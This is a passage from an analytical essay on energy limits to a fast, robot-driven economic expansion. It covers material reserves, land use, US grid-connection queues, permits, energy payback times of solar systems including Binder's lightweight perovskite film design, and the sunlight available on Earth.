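| Element | Needed for 100 TW, million tonnes | Reserves, million tonnes | Power when reserves run out, TW | Multiple of today's electricity |
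|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.31 | At most 0.19 | 60 | 17 |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 70 | 19 |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 | 130 |
| Nickel | 26 | 140 | 540 | 150 |
| Copper | 88 | 980 | 1,100 | 300 |
| Iron | 2,750 | 87,000 | 3,200 | 860 |

Binder summarises these results more loosely, and his claim about copper doesn't match his own numbers. He writes that caesium and iodine would run out at around 100 TW and tin near 1 PW, and that copper would become a limit only once panels covered most of the world's land. Covering all land would supply 6 PW, but copper reserves would run out at less than a fifth of that, and even known copper resources at less than a third.

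The caesium limit is probably the easiest to avoid. Perovskite cells use caesium mainly to make the crystal more stable, and Binder thinks versions without it should be possible. Stability would matter less in his design because its panels need to last only a year.

Iodine is harder to replace, but the sea contains at least 90 billion tonnes of it. Like uranium, it is very dilute in seawater, at about 0.06 grams per tonne. A system supplying 1 PW would need all the iodine from about 1.5 million cubic kilometres of seawater. Supplying uranium for a hundred times today's nuclear output would require slightly more seawater than that every year.

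Because the panels are short-lived, factories would also have to recover their iodine every year and put it into new panels. At 100 TW, replacing even a 5% recycling loss would take about 450,000 tonnes of iodine a year, more than ten times what the world now produces.

As with uranium, the reserve limits can increase, because companies find more when prices rise and better mining methods make poorer deposits profitable. In 1970 the world's copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes. Mines have since produced about 700 million tonnes, yet reserves have more than tripled. Known lithium resources grew about eightfold in less than twenty years once car makers wanted batteries.

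But these increases took decades, while an industrial explosion could multiply demand tenfold in seven years. A new mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production, and much of that time is spent on drilling, getting permits and raising money, which robot labour alone would not eliminate. Poorer ore also needs more machinery. Mining companies already dig up about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. Binder estimates that copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines would need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings, but that this would lower the whole economy's growth rate by only about 0.02 a year.

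## Land, grid connections and permits

Solar farms need land as well as metal, and most also need a grid connection and permission to build. There is enough land for a large expansion, but in the United States, getting connected and approved often takes much longer than construction.

### Land for one terawatt

At a good site, one terawatt of steady power takes about four terawatts of panels. A modern panel produces up to about 220 watts per square metre, so the panels alone would have an area of about 18,000 square kilometres, slightly less than New Jersey.

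A solar farm covers several times as much ground as its panels, because the rows must not shade each other. Panels that turn to follow the sun need especially wide gaps, and would cover only 25% to 40% of the ground if they lay flat. Bolinger and Bolinger (2022), in *Land Requirements for Utility-Scale PV*, traced the outlines of 736 American solar plants on satellite images. Among the newest, a typical plant with turning panels produced 394 megawatt-hours a year from each acre, or 4,047 square metres. Its average output was therefore

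394,000,000 watt-hours / (8,766 hours × 4,047 m²) ≈ 11 watts per square metre.

At that rate, one terawatt would take about 90,000 square kilometres. The United States has about 9.1 million square kilometres of land, so Patel's estimate of 1% is right if you count only the arrays.

Whole sites are larger than their arrays because they include access roads, buffer strips and ground too wet or steep to use. At Copper Mountain 3 in Nevada, the arrays occupy 69% of the leased land. pv magazine (2025) reports on a study of 719 plants in the western United States that measured entire sites and found an average of 24.7 watts of capacity per square metre. If panels average 25% of their maximum output, generating an average of one terawatt, about twice the electricity the United States uses, would take about 160,000 square kilometres, or 1.8% of the country. The United States already grows maize for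 ethanol on roughly 120,000 square kilometres.

Location affects the land needed as much as how the boundary is drawn. *U.S. Utility-Scale Solar* (Seel, Mulvaney Kemp and colleagues, 2025) reports average capacity factors from 17% in the least sunny American regions to 31% in the sunniest. At the spacing the Bolingers measured, arrays supplying a terawatt would cover about 130,000 square kilometres in the least sunny regions and 72,000 in the sunniest.

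### Deserts and farmland

The next table scales up the American averages. Farming uses about 48 million square kilometres worldwide, two-thirds of it for grazing.

| Steady solar supply | Arrays alone, million km² | Whole sites, million km² | Whole sites compared with all farmland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TW | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.3% |
| 10 TW | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3% |
| 37 TW (10 times today's electricity) | 3.3 | 6 | 12% |
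| 100 TW | 9 | 16 | 34% |
| 370 TW (100 times today's electricity) | 33 | 60 | 125% |

The Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres, so ten terawatts would fit on less than a fifth of it. A hundred terawatts would take up most of the world's desert outside the polar regions, and a hundredfold rise in electricity generation would take up more land than all the world's farms occupy.

Packing the panels closer together would reduce the land needed. Panels lying flat and nearly edge to edge in a sunny desert could average about 40 watts per square metre, the same density that Binder's figure of 6,000 TW for all the world's land is based on. Generating a hundred times today's electricity would then take about 9 million square kilometres, roughly the area of the Sahara. But flat panels can't turn to follow the sun. Seel and colleagues find that turning adds more than five percentage points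 to the capacity factor in the sunniest regions, so flat panels would have to be about a fifth more numerous for the same output. Using the extra panels seems worthwhile once land is scarcer than panels.

Developers often build on farmland anyway, because it is flat and close to power lines. In the study of 719 plants, 38% of the sites had once been cropland. Farmers can graze sheep or grow some crops between the rows of panels, but the Kleinman Center's *The Use and Potential of Agrivoltaics in the United States* counts only about 600 such projects nationwide.

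Wind farms spread over far more land but leave most of it free. Dai, Valanarasu and colleagues (2024), in *Land Resources for Wind Energy Development Requires Regionalized Characterizations*, cite averages of 2 to 4.3 watts of capacity per square metre of wind farm. If turbines average 35% of their maximum output, producing an average of one terawatt would take between 0.7 and 1.4 million square kilometres. Turbines, roads and other works typically disturb less than 5% of that land. The share is lowest on farmland, where roads already exist. Based on the team's measurements of 318 American wind farms, a terawatt of wind power in heavily used landscapes would directly disturb about 6,400 square kilometres.

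Ten terawatts of wind power would need farms spread over 7 to 14 million square kilometres, and a hundred terawatts would need half or more of the world's land. Very large wind farms also slow the wind for the turbines behind them. Wind could supply much of the first one or two doublings of electricity supply, but not a hundredfold increase.

### Why connecting a plant takes years

A new power plant can overload nearby lines or disturb the voltage, so grid operators study each one before it connects. According to *Queued Up* (Seel, 2025), a Berkeley Lab presentation on the backlog of projects waiting to connect, the studies determine what new equipment the grid needs and who pays for it. American regulators designed this process in 2003 for a system with fewer, larger plants (Seel, 2025). Now thousands of solar and battery projects apply, many of them speculative. When one drops out, the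 operator may have to redo the studies for the projects behind it in the queue.

The American Public Power Association, citing Berkeley Lab, reports that 2,061 gigawatts of power plants and storage were waiting to connect to the US grid at the end of 2025. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) puts the queue at 1,919 gigawatts at the end of June 2026, still more than the combined capacity of all power plants now running in the country.

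Developers will never build most of the capacity now waiting for a grid connection. Of the capacity in connection requests made between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. The median project that signed a connection agreement in 2025 had waited well over three years to do so. Getting from the first request to full operation takes more than five years.

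The queue has shrunk from a peak of nearly 2,600 gigawatts in 2023, partly because PJM, which runs the grid from Chicago to New Jersey, stopped taking new requests in 2022 while it cleared its backlog. PJM's queue fell from 424 gigawatts in 2023 to 31 in June 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). But 715 new projects, totalling more than 200 gigawatts, then qualified for the first round of its reformed process.

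Texas connects plants about two years faster than the rest of the country. It connects them quickly if they accept that the grid operator may cut their output when nearby lines are full. The state added about 43 gigawatts this way between 2020 and 2024, while PJM, whose grid is twice as big, added 18. These figures come from the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Grid Connection and Congestion Management*, a summary of a bill to spread similar rules, so they show the Texan system at its best, but they still suggest that the rules cause much of the delay. AI could also shorten grid connection studies, and many grid operators have started using it for them.

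### Transformers and long lines

A plant with permission to connect still needs a large transformer, which raises the voltage so that less power is lost as heat in the lines. Wood Mackenzie's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average wait for one at about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. By mid-2025 it was 128 weeks, or 143 for the units that connect power plants, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap*. pv magazine (2026) reported in May that waits for high-capacity units had reached up to four years.

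American demand for power-plant transformers grew by 274% between 2019 and 2025, doubling about every three years, and this was enough to create a shortage. An industrial explosion that doubled electricity supply every two years would need transformer production to grow much faster. Power Magazine reports that prices for large transformers have risen 77% since 2019, which gives manufacturers good reason to expand.

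New long-distance lines take even longer. Getting permits for SunZia, an 885-kilometre line built to carry wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, took about 17 years, and construction began in 2023. China, by contrast, built a 3,300-kilometre, 12-gigawatt line from Xinjiang to the east of the country in about three years. It has opened more than 40 lines of this class since 2009, or two to three a year.

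The next table compares rough times for the physical work with what American developers now face.

| Task | Time for the work itself | Time it takes now |
|---|---|---|
| Large transformer | About 3 months | 2.5 to 4 years |
| Solar farm with grid connection | About a year | More than 5 years |
| Long-distance line such as SunZia | About 3 years | About 20 years |

Robots could build more transformer factories, which would shorten the wait for transformers. They would do much less to speed up a transmission line that takes 17 years to permit.

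If solar power had to travel far, even China's pace of building transmission lines would be too slow. Carrying one terawatt from deserts to distant cities would take 83 lines of 12 gigawatts each, which would take about 30 to 40 years to build at China's present rate. A fast-growing economy would therefore have a strong reason to use its electricity close to the panels.

### Building beside the panels

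A data centre or factory with its own solar farm and batteries can avoid the connection queue, the longest power lines and most of the largest transformers. A small data centre in Nevada works this way. The computing company Crusoe built it with the solar company Erthos and the battery recycler Redwood Materials, according to Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence*.

The cost depends on how much of the power has to be solar. A system that gets 44% of its energy from renewables costs almost the same as gas alone, and one that gets 90% from solar costs $23 more per megawatt-hour, according to North American Clean Energy's *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*. If gas power cost $90 per megawatt-hour, the 90% system would raise the electricity bill by about a quarter. Energy is 10% to 15% of the cost of owning a data centre, so the total cost of ownership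 would rise by 3% or 4%. An owner might be willing to pay that to start years earlier.

Developers of off-grid data centres are looking to gas for reliable power, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). In March 2026, S&P Global compared a gas plant with solar and batteries for a hypothetical 627-megawatt data centre in West Texas, and pointed out that the owner of any private power plant bears its cost and the risk that it fails. At American averages, the solar arrays for a data centre that size would cover about 56 square kilometres.

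The 90% system also needs gas, because its generators have to power the data centre through long cloudy spells. Doubling the world's electricity this way would take nearly four terawatts of backup generators, which could be piston engines to avoid the queue for turbines. At 45% efficiency, generators supplying a tenth of the added electricity would burn about 17% as much gas as the world burns now. At ten times today's electricity, the backup would burn 1.7 times today's gas, so a much larger economy would need another form of backup. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) proposes making hydrogen from surplus solar power and storing it in underground salt caverns.

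Data centres are the easiest industry to move, since they need only power, cooling and a fibre-optic cable. Aluminium companies already build smelters where electricity is cheap. Iceland, for example, has several smelters although it mines no aluminium ore. Plants that make polysilicon, hydrogen or ammonia could also move, because shipping their products costs little compared with the electricity used to make them. Smelters would need reliable energy storage, since the metal in their pots freezes if the power fails for more than a few hours.

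Machines would account for most of the growth in energy use after the first tenfold increase. Homes, hospitals and shops have to stay near people, but owners could put many of these machines in deserts from the start. The first desert sites would cost more and take longer to build because they would also need roads, ports and water.

Sharing an existing plant's grid connection does less to avoid grid restrictions. In July 2026, Texas regulators approved a second 260-megawatt data centre beside the Goodnight wind farm, with six conditions. According to Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update*, one condition could force the site's two data centres to cut 525.5 megawatts of demand to keep the wind farm's power available to the grid, though the wind farm produces at most 265.5 megawatts. A site with no grid connection would avoid such conditions but still need permission to build.

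### Permits and local votes

When Patel asked whether orbital power would come only after solar panels covered Nevada, Musk told him to "try getting the permits for that". Covering all of Nevada's roughly 284,000 square kilometres of land with solar arrays, at the yields of the sunniest American regions, would produce about 3.9 TW, slightly more than the world's present electricity supply. Musk is right about this extreme case, because nobody would approve it.

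The arrays for Patel's terawatt would need far less land, about a quarter of the state. The federal government owns about 80% of Nevada, so national policy is decisive. Collison pointed out that Nevada also has private land. Arrays on all the nonfederal land would produce about 0.8 TW, more than the average electricity use of the United States, although towns, farms and mines occupy some of that land. Large solar plants already produce more than a quarter of the electricity generated in Nevada, so developers can get permits at a smaller scale.

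Data centres also face growing opposition. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 local measures to restrict their construction in 10 states, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters backed restrictions or bans in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Four towns there banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and five others banned them outright. By mid-November, 46 of the year's 47 votes had gone against development, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026).

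Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that anger over electricity bills and pollution drove many of the votes. People also worried about water, noise and land use. An off-grid data centre would affect its neighbours' bills less but take up far more land. A one-gigawatt site would need about 90 square kilometres of arrays.

The near-unanimous results are weaker evidence about the country as a whole than they seem, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised, and the 41 places are a tiny fraction of the roughly 19,000 American cities, towns and villages. But opposition extends beyond these places. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. A state-wide ban would be much harder to avoid than a town's.

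### Growth would move to where it is allowed

Binder answers that projects would move to states and countries that accept them. Musk's company xAI has already done this on a small scale. It had trouble with permits for its power plant in Tennessee, so it built the plant a few miles away in Mississippi. Binder argues that even an agreement between the United States and China would not stop an industrial explosion unless they also kept every other country from importing or developing the robots.

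This argument is persuasive for the first few doublings. Saudi Arabia has about 2.1 million square kilometres of land, most of it desert. Solar arrays on a third of it, at the yields of the sunniest American regions, would produce nearly 10 TW, more than two and a half times the world's current electricity output. One willing government could therefore host the first doubling, and the country could use the power to produce aluminium, chemicals or computing for export instead of exporting the electricity.

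Finding willing governments would get harder as the economy grew. At the same yields, generating ten times today's electricity would take about 2.7 million square kilometres of solar arrays, more than the area of Saudi Arabia. Packing the panels edge to edge would cut that to about 0.9 million, slightly less than the area of Egypt, but a hundredfold increase would need about 9 million even at that density. Investors could avoid most objections at first by choosing where to build, but growth on the largest scale would need the consent of many countries, including some that had already refused.

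## How quickly an energy system can reproduce itself

Building new power plants takes energy that existing plants must supply. Even where governments allow unlimited construction, a power system's growth therefore depends on its energy payback time, which is how long it takes to generate the energy used to build it. This is about a year for today's solar farms. Binder has sketched a much lighter solar power system that would take about ten days.

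### Why payback time limits growth

Suppose the world's solar farms supply one terawatt and take 18 months to repay the energy used to build them. If all their output went into building more solar farms, supply would grow at a rate of 0.67 a year. It would double in a little over 12 months, because each new farm would help build the next ones.

More generally, a system that supplies power *P* and grows at a rate *g* adds *gP* of new supply a year. If its payback time is *T* years, building that much takes *gPT* of power. The system produces only *P*, so

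*gT* ≤ 1, or *g* ≤ 1/*T*.

The shortest possible doubling time is therefore 0.693 times the payback time. Real growth has to be slower, since other industries also need energy and plants take time to build.

### Payback times of today's plants

*Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024) calculates energy payback times for rooftop solar in Europe. The next table gives these results along with typical published estimates for other plants.

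| Plant | Energy payback time | Energy counted |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon solar, European rooftop | 1.0 year | Primary |
| Cadmium telluride solar, European rooftop | 0.8 years | Primary |
| Wind turbine on land | 5–12 months | Primary |
| Nuclear reactor, without fuel | 2–6 months | Electricity |
| Gas plant, without fuel | Under a month | Electricity |

The last column matters because the primary-energy method favors solar and wind. It counts each kilowatt-hour from a panel as the fuel Europe's fossil and nuclear plants would have used to generate it, roughly three kilowatt-hours. If panel factories ran only on electricity, this would make no difference, because the method would triple the energy they used as well. But glassworks and smelters also burn fuel for heat, which the method does not triple. If electric heaters had to replace that heat one for one, a payback of one year in primary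 energy would become between one and three years in electricity, which is the better measure for an economy that runs on solar power.

Stucki and colleagues assume that each kilowatt of panels produces 976 kilowatt-hours a year. But at a very sunny site it would produce about 2,200, which would cut the payback time by more than half.

Factories have also improved since 2022, the reference year for those results. pv magazine's *IEA PVPS updates benchmark PV life cycle inventory with 83 factory assessments* (2026) reports that in newer data, from 2022 to 2025, thinner wafers and finer saw wires waste less silicon. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) still puts the energy payback time at about a year, depending on location.

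Long construction times can slow an energy system's growth even when its plants have short payback times. Making the steel and concrete in a typical 1970s nuclear reactor takes only about 12 days' worth of its electricity. If the whole plant had a payback time of four months but took five years to build, the average lag between using materials and producing electricity would be two and a half years. With 1/*T* as the growth rate before lags, the one-sector equation then gives a doubling time of at least 1.1 years. Solar farms with a payback time of 19 months but an average lag of only 0.3 years could double almost as fast, in about 1.3 years.

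### The slowest industry to copy itself

Every industry has its own payback time. For the steel industry, it is the time needed to make enough steel for a complete copy of the industry, including the steel for the mills, the machines that build the mills, and the trucks that carry the ore.

In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, Binder calculates this time for each American industry from the same input-output tables he used to calculate his growth rates. The next table gives his results for the present energy mix and for an economy that runs entirely on solar electricity.

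| Industry | Payback with today's energy mix | Payback with solar only |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Growth rate of the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |
| Doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

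With today's mix, electricity takes the longest to reproduce itself, though machine tools take almost as long. None of these industries limits growth on its own. A payback time of 41 days would allow a growth rate of about 9 a year, but the economy grows at only 1.15 a year because it has to reproduce all its industries at once.

In an all-solar economy, a power industry that takes 572 days (1.57 years) to generate as much energy as was used to build it can't grow faster than 0.64 a year. The whole economy grows at only 0.48 a year because it also needs electricity to copy everything else. At that rate, the power industry would use 75% of all electricity to expand itself, leaving 25% for the growth of every other industry.

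The rate of 1.15 is well above the 0.79 that Binder found earlier for the same energy mix. For both, he assumes robots at realistic prices and plants running around the clock. For the higher rate, he also leaves out the offices, canteens and drivers' cabs that robots would not need, and much of the cost of management. Most of the saving comes from offices and shops. Binder is more confident about this change than about the others he makes in Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

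Neither rate includes construction lags. With lags as short as Binder thinks robots could make them, the rates fall to 0.88 and 0.68. The solar rate of 0.48 also leaves out lags, and Binder's description of that power industry includes solar panels but doesn't mention storage. An average lag of 0.3 years would lengthen its doubling time from 17 months to about 20, and batteries would lengthen it further. This fits Binder's estimate for general readers that an economy without fossil fuels would double in closer to two years than one.

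Better energy technology could remove only part of the limit on growth. When Binder sets the energy used by every industry to zero, the growth rate rises from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, which shortens the doubling time from seven months to five and a half. Machine tools and steel then limit growth. An all-solar economy has much more to gain from a redesign, because the same change would triple its growth rate from 0.48 to about 1.5.

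### A solar power system built to last one year

Most of a silicon panel's weight protects it for decades outdoors, which is a poor use of materials in a fast-growing economy. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow about a billionfold over a machine's 30-year life, so the machine's output would hardly matter for almost all of that time.

Binder therefore designs every part of his power system to last one year. His panel is a plastic film that robots would unroll on the ground and fasten with steel staples. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, compared with roughly 11 kilograms for a silicon panel. Two layers of perovskite, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, absorb different colours of light. About half the energy needed to make the film goes into the plastic sheets around them, and most of the rest goes into thin layers of aluminium oxide that keep out water.

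He assumes that sunlight at a good site averages 200 watts per square metre over day and night, that the film converts 25% of it, and that dust, heat and wiring reduce the output by a fifth. The film therefore supplies

200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre.

Making a square metre takes about 4.1 megajoules, so the film alone would repay its energy in little more than a day.

The film would need other equipment to supply a factory at night or one far away. The next table gives the energy used to make each part of a system that stores power overnight and sends it 1,000 kilometres. A one-watt supply delivers one megajoule in 11.6 days.

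| Part | Megajoules per watt of average supply | Days to repay |
|---|---|---|
| Film | 0.154 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and long-distance line | 0.572 | 6.6 |
| Iron-air batteries | 0.174 | 2.0 |
| Total | 0.90 | 10.4 |

The film's share is higher than it would be without storage because the iron-air batteries return only about 55% of the energy put into them, compared with 85% to 90% for lithium batteries. But lithium batteries need about ten times as much material for the same storage, while iron-air batteries are made mainly from iron ore, which costs almost nothing.

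The long-distance line takes about half of all the energy. Binder chooses bare aluminium wires on steel towers, as grid companies do today. High voltage keeps the wires thin but needs taller towers, and he finds the best compromise at about 500,000 volts above and below ground. The design puts batteries at the solar farm so the line can carry a steady current day and night. Without batteries there, the line would carry all its power in daylight and need about 2.5 times as much aluminium, and the system's payback time would rise from 10.4 days to 12.3.

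A factory beside the film would not need the line, which would cut the energy payback time to 4.3 days. With a 3,000-kilometre line, the payback time would be 28 days. These figures use the energy that industry now needs to make each material. If every process needed only the thermodynamic minimum, the payback time of the 1,000-kilometre system would be 3.4 days, but industry is unlikely to get close to that minimum.

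### Counting the factories

An energy payback time of 10.4 days would allow energy supply to double in about a week if the factories that made the equipment took no energy to build. But as Shulman points out, a fast-growing system has to put energy into building its factories before they have made much equipment.

Binder accounts for this with a break-even time for each kind of factory, which is how long it must run before the energy that has gone into its products equals the energy used to build it. For example, his aluminium smelting cell takes 2.63 terajoules to build (a terajoule is a million megajoules). It makes 810 tonnes of metal a year, which takes 62 terajoules, so it breaks even after about 16 days.

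In a system growing at a rate *g* per day, the average factory is 1/*g* days old. A factory with a break-even time of *b* days therefore raises the energy cost of its products by a factor of 1 + *bg*. Aluminium accounts for 2.97 days of the system's payback time, so the smelting cells add about 2.97 × 16 × *g*, or roughly 46*g* days. Binder adds up all 36 manufacturing processes and gets 154*g*, for a total payback time of 10.4 + 154*g* days. At the fastest possible growth, *g* is one divided by that total, so

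10.4*g* + 154*g*² = 1.

The solution is *g* = 0.0536 per day, which gives a doubling time of about 13 days. At that rate, 56% of the energy would go into the power system and 44% into its factories. Smelting aluminium, making towers and producing silicon power switches account for 60% of the factory term.

Binder then adds delays. On average, about two and a half days pass between when a material uses energy and when it starts helping to supply it, partly because a solar farm that robots finish at sunset produces nothing until morning. He expects most factories to take two to three weeks to build, and the hottest furnaces up to five weeks, because workers or robots have to warm them slowly to avoid cracking the lining. The next table gives his results for four versions of the system.

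| Distance and storage | Payback, days | Doubling time without lags, days | Doubling time with lags, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| On site, no storage | 1.7 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| On site, with storage | 4.3 | 7.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 | 19 | 23 |
| 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 | 13 | 16 |

If energy supply doubled every 16 days, it would grow a thousandfold in under six months. But these growth rates are upper limits, because they account only for energy and leave out possible shortages of robots, trucks and computer chips.

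### Less favourable assumptions

The numbers are less precise than they look. Binder used an AI model, Claude, to help design the system and to estimate how light each factory could be and how long it would take to build. No company has built factories like these. He compared the ten most important with today's equivalents, and most were up to six times lighter. The fleet of delivery trucks was 19 times lighter because he assumes it runs day and night.

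The calculation holds up well under worse assumptions. One row of the next table comes from Binder, who repeated the calculation with the amount of machinery that industry uses today. The other rows are rough estimates made by changing his equation for the 1,000-kilometre system with storage.

| Assumption | Doubling time, days |
|---|---|
| Binder's design, without lags | 13 |
| All the power equipment wears out after 30 days | 16 |
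| Half of the power equipment fails as soon as it is installed | 21 |
| Batteries cover a week with a third of the usual sunlight | 25 |
| Today's factories (Binder) | 32 |
| Each factory takes 168 days to build, like Tesla's in Shanghai | 32 |

The most important correction is for cloudy weather. Binder's batteries appear to hold about 12 hours of average supply, which is barely enough for one night. Getting through the cloudy week would take about 112 hours of storage and raise the payback time from 10.4 days to about 27. Backup from old gas plants would avoid the need for this extra storage at first.

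If half the equipment failed, the batteries had to cover a cloudy week, and factories like today's took 168 days to build, all at once, supply would double in roughly three and a half months. That is eight times slower than Binder's design without lags but still about four times faster than the limit for today's solar farms, so the energy argument for a lighter system does not depend on the AI model having sized every factory correctly.

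Replacing short-lived equipment takes little energy while the system grows quickly, because most of the equipment is new anyway. Even after growth stopped, replacing the whole system every year would take about 3% of its output, compared with 4% to 6% for silicon solar farms that last 25 years.

The work of replacing the film would be a bigger problem. Each year, every terawatt would need about 38,000 square kilometres of new film, nearly the area of Switzerland, and robots would have to collect some four million tonnes of old film. Wind could tear a sheet this light loose from its staples, and hail could puncture the layers that keep out water. Binder's allowance for dust and heat does not cover wind or hail damage.

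### How ready the film and batteries are

Nobody has run film or batteries like Binder's at scale for a year. The closest products use some of the same materials but differ in most of their design.

Philipps and Warmuth report laboratory efficiency records of 26.9% for perovskite alone and up to 35% for perovskite on top of silicon, while commercial silicon panels reach just under 25%. Binder's film stacks one perovskite on another, a design for which he cites a laboratory record of 28%. He expects 22% to 25% after the losses from turning cells into panels. His calculation uses 25%, so a film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick would have to match the best silicon panels on sale. At 22%, the film would need about 14% more area to produce the same power.

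Lifetime is less certain, because light, heat and damp all break perovskite down. One of the two layers in a stacked perovskite cell also usually contains tin, which reacts easily with oxygen. In laboratory tests, these cells have typically kept 80% to 90% of their output for several hundred hours of continuous light, and the best for somewhat more than a thousand. A year at Binder's site would deliver as much light as about 1,750 hours of full sun. The tests also leave out most of the stress of hot days, cold nights and rain.

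Simpler perovskite cells last much longer if glass protects them. In 2025 the research centre Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin reported four years of outdoor measurements on small cells between glass panes. The cells' summer output fell only slightly from year to year. Chinese companies connected a one-megawatt perovskite solar farm in Inner Mongolia in late 2023, and in 2025 two of them opened factories designed to make about a gigawatt of panels a year. These results are encouraging for perovskite, but they come from rigid, heavy panels and don't show that a thin plastic sheet would keep out water for a year.

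The film might not need to last that long. In a system that doubled every two weeks, the average sheet would be less than three weeks old, and growth would slow only a little even if equipment failed after 30 days. Several months would be enough, and the lifetime of today's laboratory cells is probably close to that. Making thousands of square kilometres of film without defects may be harder than making it last.

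The energy used in that manufacturing is also uncertain. The review *Life-Cycle Assessment of Innovative Industrial Processes for Photovoltaic Production* (2025) points out that earlier studies compared the payback times of devices, and argues that industrial production needs its own assessment. Coating a small cell evenly takes little energy, but a production line also needs clean air, solvents and a way to reject bad film.

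Iron-air batteries are closer to commercial use, but in a form that discharges more slowly. Form Energy, an American company, makes batteries that discharge over about 100 hours, and it began building a 1.5-megawatt pilot in Minnesota in 2024. Binder's batteries would have to discharge overnight, about eight times as fast, and recharge the next day. They also rely on a cheap catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, while a year of nightly use would add up to more than 4,000. Binder allows for this and finds that simpler catalysts would lower efficiency only from 55% to 50%.

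### How much a redesign would help

An economy that still used today's methods for everything else could not make full use of a power system that doubled in two weeks. Binder's result for free energy caps that economy's growth at about 1.5 a year. The next table interpolates roughly between that result and his result for solar to show how growth would change as the power industry's payback time shortened.

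| Payback time of the power industry | Growth rate per year | Doubling time of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 19 months (today's solar farms) | 0.48 | 17 months |
| 9 months | 0.74 | 11 months |
| 3 months | 1.1 | 7 months |
| 10 days | 1.4 | 6 months |
| Free energy | 1.5 | 5.5 months |

Most of the gain comes from cutting the payback time to about three months, at which point a solar economy could grow nearly as fast as one with today's mix of fuels. Cutting it further to ten days would shorten each doubling by only about another month. A sturdier film that lasted five years, or a silicon panel with much less glass and metal, could therefore be nearly as useful as Binder's design and easier to trust.

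Moving today's solar panels from a good American site to the sunniest regions would raise output by about a quarter and shorten the energy payback time from 19 months to about 15. Getting to three months would require much lighter equipment.

Growing faster than this would also depend on redesigning machinery. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with his power system, but he is less sure about robots, vehicles and chips, which have longer supply chains. An engineer who commented on Part 3 proposed making the machines smaller, because a cutting tool or robot arm finishes sooner when it has less distance to move. He calculated that a workshop a fifth of normal size could copy itself in about five weeks, though nobody has built one. Ovens and electric motors would not speed up in the same way.

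Copying today's solar farms is therefore enough to power an economy that doubles every 1.5 to 2 years, if storage and construction lags stay small. Doubling in well under a year without fossil fuels would require redesigned plants, but not fusion or power from orbit.

The two approaches also suit different stages of growth. A film industry that began with one gigawatt of average supply and doubled every six months would need about 12 doublings, or six years, to match the world's present electricity generation. Existing factories already add about 80 gigawatts of average supply a year, so they would provide most of the early growth while engineers tested whether the film survives a winter.

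## How much energy use the Earth can take

A power system that can copy itself in months will still stop growing once it runs out of energy to collect or makes the planet too hot. Wind and falling water offer far less energy than sunlight. Reactors could in principle outgrow all three, but nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth gets rid of extra heat only by warming.

### From sunlight to electricity

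NASA's *Earth's Energy Budget* puts the sunlight arriving at the top of the atmosphere at 340 watts per square metre, averaged over the whole globe, day and night. That is about 174,000 TW over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres. Clouds, air and bright ground reflect 29% of it to space, the air absorbs 23%, and land and sea absorb 48%. BioNumbers' *Solar power arriving to earth from the sun (worldwide average)* gives nearly the same totals, with 175,000 TW arriving and 120,000 TW absorbed.

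The next table follows the sunlight down to Binder's figure of 6,000 TW, or 6 petawatts, for panels on all the world's land.

| Stage | Power, TW |
|---|---|
| Sunlight at the top of the atmosphere | 174,000 |
| Absorbed by land and sea | 84,000 |
| Falling on land, at 200 watts per square metre | 30,000 |
| Converted by panels that are 25% efficient | 7,500 |
| Left after dust, heat and wiring losses | 6,000 |

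The final figure is somewhat high, because 200 watts per square metre is the value for a good site, and the world's land includes Antarctica and a lot of cloudy northern forest.

Shulman estimated in 2020 that solar power could supply more than a thousand times as much energy as people now use. His estimate is higher mainly because it includes the oceans, which cover 71% of the planet. At Binder's 40 watts per square metre, panels over the entire surface would supply about 20,000 TW, just over a thousand times today's primary energy use. Shulman also assumed more efficient panels, so his estimate allows for some gaps in coverage. He expected floating panels to cost more, especially in rough water far from land, and thought they would make sense only in a vastly larger economy.

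Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) go further in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, putting the possible increase from solar power on Earth at about 3,000 times. If they mean primary energy, that is 57,000 TW, or two-thirds of all the sunlight that land and sea absorb, a larger share than any existing panel can convert. If they mean electricity, it is 11,000 TW, which would still require panels over more than half the planet.

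### Why wind runs out sooner

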